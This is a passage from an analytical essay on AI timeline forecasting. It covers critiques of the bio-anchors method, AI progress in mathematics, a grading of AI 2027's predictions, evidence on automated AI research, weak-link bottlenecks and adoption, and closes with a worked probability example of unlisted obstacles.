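Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast that relies on similar reasoning, so he has some stake in defending the method. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method was unsound. Averaging several guesses helps if each is a noisy measurement of the right quantity, but the computation done by prehistoric worms may have nothing to do with building AI. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors roughly cancelled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The critic answers that a method that produces some absurd estimates also gives reason to doubt its sensible-looking ones.

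The critic and Alexander also disagree about test-time compute, letting a finished system calculate for longer before it answers. The critic thinks it explains much of the recent speed-up and is the kind of new idea that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned would upset Cotra's projections. Alexander thinks its effect is too small to matter on a scale of 12 orders of magnitude.

Another objection concerns Cotra's estimate that human-made systems were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. It drew on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They therefore provided little evidence of how advanced AI was in 2020.

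Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure favoured a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander doubts this because Cotra had almost no other research on methods to choose from. The commenter replies that when Cotra later moved her median to 2040, none of her five or so changes simply raised that input. In 2020, a reasonable version of the model could evidently have given an earlier date.

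The input has clearly proved wrong, but human-level AI still hasn't arrived, so the date of 2050 only looks too late compared with newer forecasts. The same basic approach has also produced dates that were too early. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec, who compared computers with the brain's processing power, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040.

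### Mathematics

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics were at first much too early and later much too late. In 1958, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. A fair candidate for such a theorem came in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about 60 years old.

In 2016 the researchers in Grace's survey thought machines would need more than 40 years to routinely find and prove theorems fit for top journals. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI score in June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They expected 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%.

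In early 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard. One such result is weak evidence that forecasts of AI progress tend to be too low, but Steinhardt's forecasters had also underestimated it.

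Progress then accelerated. djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines long and written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Volunteers verified it within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

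The later forecasters may have erred by assuming that research needs a kind of insight machines couldn't acquire by practice. But a computer can check a formal proof without human help, so developers can let a system try enormous numbers of proofs and keep those that work. Failed attempts also cost little. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in October 2026 after giving its model about 4,000. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

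People still do some of the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, writes that Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and mathematicians do not yet understand it. A forecast that AI would prove the hypothesis could therefore come true years before a forecast that mathematicians would learn from the proof.

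### What *AI 2027* got right and wrong

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published a detailed scenario in which AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes superhuman during 2027. They later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The scenario contains many claims that people can now check:

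| Claim | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| AI assistants can order food or edit a budget, but few people use them | Mid-2025 | Correct |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months in late 2025 | 0–2 months |
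| AI automates much of the work of coding | Early 2026 | Broadly correct |
| China's government merges the country's AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| Best Chinese models' distance behind the leader | About 6 months in mid-2026 | About 7 months |

The first five outcomes come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the scenario's own team scored it in February 2026. They estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, something the scenario places 20 months after publication would take 31 months:

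20 / 0.65 ≈ 31

The percentage depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives an average pace of 75%, but the team averaged by category so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase may come from the team dropping the old benchmark predictions from mid-2025, where progress had been slow.

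### How the authors revised their dates

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. One of the milestones they forecast is the Automated Coder, AI that a company would keep if it had to choose between the AI and its human programmers. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median date for this milestone moved from early 2032 at the start of 2026 to mid-2030 by April, when Kokotajlo's was mid-2028.

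In August the team estimated the date in three ways: from the length of tasks AI could complete, from how much it sped up programmers, and from company revenue. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. Less than three months later, the forecasts changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company would choose such a system working alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than the Automated Coder, yet the new date is earlier than the one they gave in April for the Automated Coder.

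The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

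Agreement among the three methods is reassuring only if their errors are independent, and the same people had chosen the inputs for all three. METR's estimate is imprecise, since METR wouldn't be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, forecasters who move their dates both earlier and later are in a better position than Good, who moved his date further into the future as the work went on.

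### Tests and wide use

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise by 13 percentage points by mid-2025, from 72% when the forecast began. It rose by 2.5 points, less than a fifth as much. Respondents to a larger survey, covered by Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, also overestimated progress on this test. They expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%. However, they underestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, expecting only about half of what the companies actually earned.

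Forecasts of how much AI speeds up work have been less reliable than forecasts of test scores or data-centre construction. When the AI Futures Project wrote its scenario, it overestimated how much AI tools were already helping programmers, and this error carried into its forecast. In a later randomised trial by METR, experienced developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI. Second Thoughts, a blog, noted that by the team's own scoring, the speed-up in AI research had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while test scores and data-centre construction raised the overall figure to 65%. By November the AI Futures Project thought the speed-up was ahead of schedule, though good measurements of it are still scarce.

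Success on a test also depends on the kind of task it contains. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* measures ability by the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. It reports that this length was around 20 times greater for software tasks that are cheap and easy to check than for METR's standard set, rather than the expected four times or so. For tasks picked at random from the ordinary work of AI companies, the length was half to a third as long as for METR's set. Extrapolating from the easily checked tasks would therefore overestimate the length of ordinary tasks AI can complete by a factor of 40 to 60.

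Mathematics is an extreme case of work that is easy to check, and AI's results there have yet to be used outside the field. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's October results, but he expects some once people or AI systems understand the ideas well enough to apply them.

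## Which obstacles AI timeline estimates should include

Which obstacles an AI timeline should include depends on the milestone. A forecast of when AI will be able to do a kind of work, at any cost, has to include missing abilities, training data and computing power. A forecast of when most employers will use AI for that work also has to include price, demand and the law. If the milestone requires AI to invent a new machine, the forecast has to include the time needed to build and test it.

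| Milestone | Obstacles the estimate should cover |
|---|---|
| AI can do a kind of work | Missing abilities, training data, computing power |
| AI makes AI research as a whole much faster | The same, plus slow experiments, checking and human decisions |
| Most employers use AI for the work | Missing abilities, plus price, demand, reorganisation, liability and regulation |
| People use a machine that AI invented | All of these, plus materials, factories and physical tests |

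Some disputes about AI timelines disappear once both sides forecast the same milestone. Others remain because people disagree about how many obstacles are left and whether AI itself will remove them.

### How many abilities are missing?

In a 2025 podcast, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked at the research institute Epoch AI, tried to find out why their forecasts differed so much. Erdil expected it to take about 35 years for economic growth to exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row, while Barnett expected 10 to 15.

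Barnett counted the broad abilities AI had already acquired: playing games in the late 2010s, using language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning a few years later. Perhaps only three or four were left. One was agency (carrying out a plan and adapting it when circumstances change), and another might be robotics. At the past rate, AI would acquire the rest in 10 to 15 years.

Erdil replied that the past rate had depended on computing power growing about a billionfold while AI acquired those three abilities, or roughly a thousandfold for each. Erdil expected computing power to grow slightly more than another thousandfold by 2030, which might be enough for one more ability, and to grow more slowly after that. Barnett conceded that this was a good point.

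Erdil also distrusted the count of remaining problems, because people notice a missing ability only when it starts to hold AI back. Until then, other weaknesses hide it. Somebody in 2010 could also have said that only one or two problems remained. Erdil therefore assumes that more abilities are missing than anyone can list, a correction that people in the fault-tree experiment failed to make. Barnett answered that AI may need all the abilities together before it transforms the economy, so its small economic effect so far doesn't show that many are missing, and Erdil agreed.

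Neither of them could check the count, because nobody has defined what a single ability is. If a forecaster splits agency into planning, memory and learning from mistakes, the list grows by two although nothing about AI has changed. Erdil's point about computing power doesn't have this problem, since people can measure computing power.

In 2023, Erdil thought it would take 40 years to build AI that could do any job a person could do remotely. By 2025 he had shortened his estimate to about 30 years, because he had underestimated both AI's progress in mathematics and AI companies' revenue. He said he would shorten it further if AI's agency improved rapidly, for example if an AI system could play an unfamiliar Pokémon game without having read a guide to it. At the time, one of Anthropic's models had taken about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a game it had read about many times.

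### What agents can do at an AI company

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since that conversation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents finish research tasks without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is evidence for Barnett, because finishing a day's work unaided takes some agency. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 5% to 43%, the average success rate rises from 23% to 46%, even though the agents haven't improved. A shift that large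 in seven months seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. They failed at 75% of those that involved code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one didn't affect the other, an agent would complete both only about a fifth of the time:

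0.79 × 0.25 ≈ 0.20

A researcher had already defined all of these tasks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what agents do when given only a question. They gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both.

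Kapoor and Narayanan's essay about the experiment, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course afterwards. When an AI reviewing tool criticised their work, they added caveats instead of trying something else. They finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

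Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for taking one side of this debate. However, a second model with different supporting software failed in the same ways. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) used another test, InnovationEval, and also concluded from early evidence that AI can't yet do so.

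These results suggest that judgement is now a bigger obstacle than coding, at least in open-ended research. But developers might not need much judgement if they can improve AI by working on problems where a computer can measure success. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that approach to speed up narrow work, such as making models cheaper to run, without causing explosive progress. Agents may also be starting to contribute ideas. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's staff said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, but credited people with the ideas they discussed for the recent GPT-6 Astra model.

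### The slowest necessary task

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones argues that a few tasks AI can't do could hold back everything else. He observes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet its user isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers do calculations extremely fast, but a person still has to decide what to calculate. Jones calls such tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart because a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed.

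Computer scientists know the same idea as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed. If every part is necessary, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.02 times |
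| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so on this reasoning an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The table also shows how progress can be slow at first and fast later. Automating the first half of the work doubles the speed of the job, but raising the automated share from 90% to 99% multiplies the speed by about five. Jones expects growth to accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

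Forecasts differ on when AI will greatly speed up economic growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a model of the American economy to historical data. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, its results include output only 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become visible some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, predicts at least 30%, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another model with bottlenecks, in which growth can still explode if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

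These are forecasts of economic output, not of AI's abilities, so a reader could accept Jones and Tonetti's figure for 2040 and still expect AI to outperform the best human researchers by 2030.

Weak links might also slow down AI research itself. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers could never use more than twice as much code as before, however fast they wrote it. They are producing eight times as much, so the strictest version of the weak-link argument seems not to apply here. With a standard formula that lets people partly replace one kind of work with another, a researcher's total output rises by a factor of

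8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Research also needs computing power to run experiments. Kwa uses an estimate in which people's work has a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45, so the overall pace of research would rise by

2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77

With these weights, making researchers ten times as productive would speed up research only about 3.5 times, unless the company also got more computing power. Kwa says companies' computing power triples every year, which by itself would multiply the speed of research by about 1.6 each year.

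This calculation is weak because lines of code are a poor measure of useful work. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may use it to generate code they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa allows for some of this and estimates the gain in a researcher's output at about 2.5 times, but notes that others at METR disagree.

### Can faster research remove its own bottlenecks?

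Many people with short timelines think that automated research will shorten whatever obstacles remain, including those nobody has noticed yet. They now have some measurements on their side. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report that led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward, Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast as before on a combined index of tests. (The central estimate is 1.9 times, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

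Outsiders can't check that conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The speed-up also depends on the calculation method. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, on which agents were already strong, and provides little information about the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

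METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot study that avoids some of these problems. It randomly assigned people to work with either an older or a newer Anthropic model, and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same program for training a model. People with the newer model took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the goal was a shorter running time, which is easy to measure, so this task also required little judgement about what was worth doing.

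Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that AI has already automated a major component of AI research. By Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and some of the ratings came from Claude. If Claude did that 26% in no time and helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only

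1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

So if AI really explains most of METR's larger figure, it must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's figures in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the early ones. Companies presumably delegate the easiest work first, so the trend could slow just as the remaining tasks become most important. It could also continue if better agents help train their successors for those tasks.

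Faster research may create new bottlenecks too. The Rundown AI reports that the day after OpenAI released its mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. If agents produce ideas for better AI at a similar rate, somebody will have to find out which ideas work. Checking a new training method may require an expensive experiment, unlike checking a formal proof.

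*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that current evidence isn't good enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop. It also warns that people may be unable to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance. This uncertainty is a reason for timeline estimates to give wide ranges of dates rather than late dates.

### Adoption and permission

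In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to set the pace of AI's effects on society. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, separate invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation that applies them. Diffusion begins with individuals making simple apps and continues as people and organisations adapt to what they can now do. Each stage has its own obstacles, so it takes time for a better model to lead to a better product, and for a good product to change how a hospital works. Narayanan and Kapoor expect use to lag decades behind capability where mistakes could seriously harm people.

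This could be true even if AI research speeds up tenfold, because it concerns a different milestone. *AI is not normal technology* objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor chose electricity and the internet as their reference class, but someone who thinks AI will soon do most of the work of adopting AI could reasonably reject that choice. An agent that can redesign a company's software and train its staff would remove some of the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity.

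So far, AI adoption has been fast where mistakes do little harm and slow where they can do serious harm. The leading AI companies earned about twice as much as forecasters expected in 2025, while driverless taxis were still limited to a few cities years after the first public service. This fits the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, whose strongest claim is about dangerous and important uses.

AI companies are unusual because they develop the technology and decide for themselves whether to use it. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A forecast of automated AI research can therefore include a much shorter adoption delay than a forecast of AI use in hospitals.

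Companies or governments could still delay AI research directly. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Either would postpone new capabilities as well as their use. Forecasters can give a slowdown its own probability or state that their dates assume there won't be one. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a date was missed because the technology was harder than expected or because companies or governments chose to slow down.

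### What AI is then expected to build

Some AI forecasts also predict that AI will quickly invent other technologies. In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that such forecasts combine two claims. The first, which Epoch AI finds plausible, is that AI will rapidly become far more capable once it automates AI research. The second is that this AI will then, within a few years, build extraordinary technologies such as molecular machines or spacecraft that travel at almost the speed of light. People have studied how capable AI might become but have rarely worked out how hard these technologies would be to develop.

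Epoch AI proposes that a researcher choose one technology and define it concretely, state how many AI workers there are and how capable and fast they are, and then estimate how long those workers would need or what resources they would use.

Suppose a million AI engineers, each as good as the best human engineer, are trying to bring one tonne of platinum back to Earth from an asteroid. They might finish a design within days, but OSIRIS-REx took seven years to bring its sample back from Bennu. If the engineers needed three such trips in a row, each to correct what went wrong on the last, the trips would take 21 years however fast the engineers thought. They could reduce this by designing faster spacecraft, or by sending ten different machines at once. An estimate of how long the project would take would therefore depend mostly on how much they could learn without going to an asteroid.

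Epoch AI answers three objections to its proposal. One is that people have already done this work. Economists have estimated how AI would affect growth, but you can't tell from a growth rate whether a particular weapon or medicine exists. Others have done exploratory engineering, but mostly without stating what kind of AI would do the work. Epoch AI knows of one public exception, in which Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size within weeks.

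Another objection is that the future is too uncertain. Epoch AI replies that its proposal is easier than ordinary forecasting, because researchers only have to find a plausible way to build something with given resources, not predict when somebody will build it. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke both succeeded at this. But such work can miss things, as von Braun's did when he could calculate the fuel for 950 flights but not the labour between them. If researchers have to leave out obstacles that only practice would reveal, their estimates are more likely to be too short than too long.

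Critics also object that nobody can predict what an AI far more intelligent than people would do. Epoch AI suggests first considering a billion AIs that match the best human experts. If they could build molecular machines in a few years, more intelligent AIs could too. But if they would fail, more intelligent AIs might still find a better method, although the exercise would show which obstacle that method had to overcome.

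### An illustrative estimate

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each of these disagreements matters. A company hopes that AI will run its research without people in three years. It must first overcome three obstacles, one after another: research judgement, checking results, and a shortage of computing power. Each has a 70% chance of taking one year and a 30% chance of taking four, independently of the others.

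The company meets its three-year target only if every obstacle takes one year:

0.7³ ≈ 0.34

The average total is longer:

3 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4) = 5.7 years

The most likely outcome is six years, with exactly one obstacle taking four years. The company's plan will probably be late, but it isn't absurd, since each step on its own will probably take one year.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fourth obstacle of the same kind that nobody has listed. If it exists, it adds at least a year, so the company can't finish within three years. The chance of success within three years therefore halves to 17%, and the average time rises by 0.95 years, half of the 1.9 years an obstacle takes on average, to 6.65 years.

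Other routes raise the chance again. If two companies follow independent routes like this one, the chance that at least one succeeds within three years is

1 − (1 − 0.17)² ≈ 0.31

With five independent routes, it is 61%. The table adds two cases in which AI speeds up the work. Every row after the first includes the possible fourth obstacle.

| Assumption | Chance of success within three years | Average time until the first success |
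|---|---|---|
| Only the three listed obstacles | 34% | 5.7 years |
| A 50% chance of an unlisted obstacle | 17% | 6.65 years |
| Two independent routes | 31% | 5.1 years |
| Five independent routes | 61% | 3.8 years |
| One route, and AI halves the time for every obstacle | 51% | 3.3 years |
| One route, and AI halves the time for judgement and checking only | 29% | 4.75 years |

Erdil would mainly change the estimated chance of unlisted obstacles, and might expect several. Barnett would keep the list short. Mowshowitz thinks AI is already shortening the delays these obstacles cause, while Jones would ask which delays it can't shorten. Gwern would ask how many routes there are. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept any row, because they would add time for adoption afterwards.

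The rows with several routes overstate the chance of success if AI companies share their obstacles. If the unlisted obstacle, when it exists, blocks every route, the chance of success within three years is 28% with two routes and 44% with five, and it can't exceed 50% with any number of routes. The major developers use similar methods and chips, so counting each company as an independent route would be a mistake.

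### Why a fixed delay doesn't help

Even if forecasters tend to overlook obstacles, adding a few years to every AI timeline would badly mislead anyone preparing for an early arrival. In the example, the possible fourth obstacle adds 0.95 years on average, so adding 0.95 years to the original plan gives the correct average of 6.65 years. But the earliest possible finish would then be almost four years away, so the estimated chance of success within three years would be zero instead of 17%.

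An unlisted obstacle lowers the chance of success by near dates much more than by distant ones. In the example, it halves the chance of success within three years but lowers the chance within ten years only from 97% to 94%. A forecaster who allows for such an obstacle should spread the probability over more years rather than move the whole forecast later.

A fixed delay would also count unlisted obstacles twice in any forecast that already allowed for them. And some past AI forecasts were too early, while others were too late. Adding five years to every forecast would have improved Simon's date for a chess champion but worsened the later forecasts of mathematical progress, which were already too late. Reference class forecasting would avoid this, but nobody has yet automated a field of research, so there are no finished projects to compare.

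A better correction changes only the input that the evidence concerns. After METR's report, for example, a forecaster might shorten the estimate for the well-specified parts of AI research and leave the estimates for judgement and adoption unchanged. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues would be a reason to lengthen the estimate for judgement, but not for coding.

### What would favour each side

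The next few years should provide better evidence, provided that people agree beforehand on what would count.

| What happens | Which view it favours |
|---|---|
| Agents steadily improve at unfamiliar, open-ended work, and revenue follows | Barnett's, that few abilities are missing |
| Agents pass today's tests of judgement, but research still needs people for reasons nobody has listed | Erdil's, that new bottlenecks will keep appearing |
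| AI leads 90% of research tasks, but research goes only two or three times as fast | Jones's, that weak links hold back the whole |
| The speed-up passes five times, even for a company that gets little extra computing power | That automated research removes its own bottlenecks |
| AI outperforms specialists for years, but hospitals and courts work much as before | Narayanan and Kapoor's, that adoption sets the pace |

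Some of these observations will be hard to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Companies hold most of the data on how fast their research is going. A slowdown would be hard to interpret, because it could come from a missing ability, a shortage of chips or a government order, and only a missing ability would support Erdil's view.

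Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI has automated each one. The lowest scores will be more informative than the average. If the average rises while a few necessary tasks stay near zero, people will still have to do those tasks, which will become the bottleneck. If the lowest scores rise as quickly as the others did, forecasters will have much less reason to expect the last stage of automation to take the longest. The list could be incomplete, and Epoch AI asks readers to report missing tasks.
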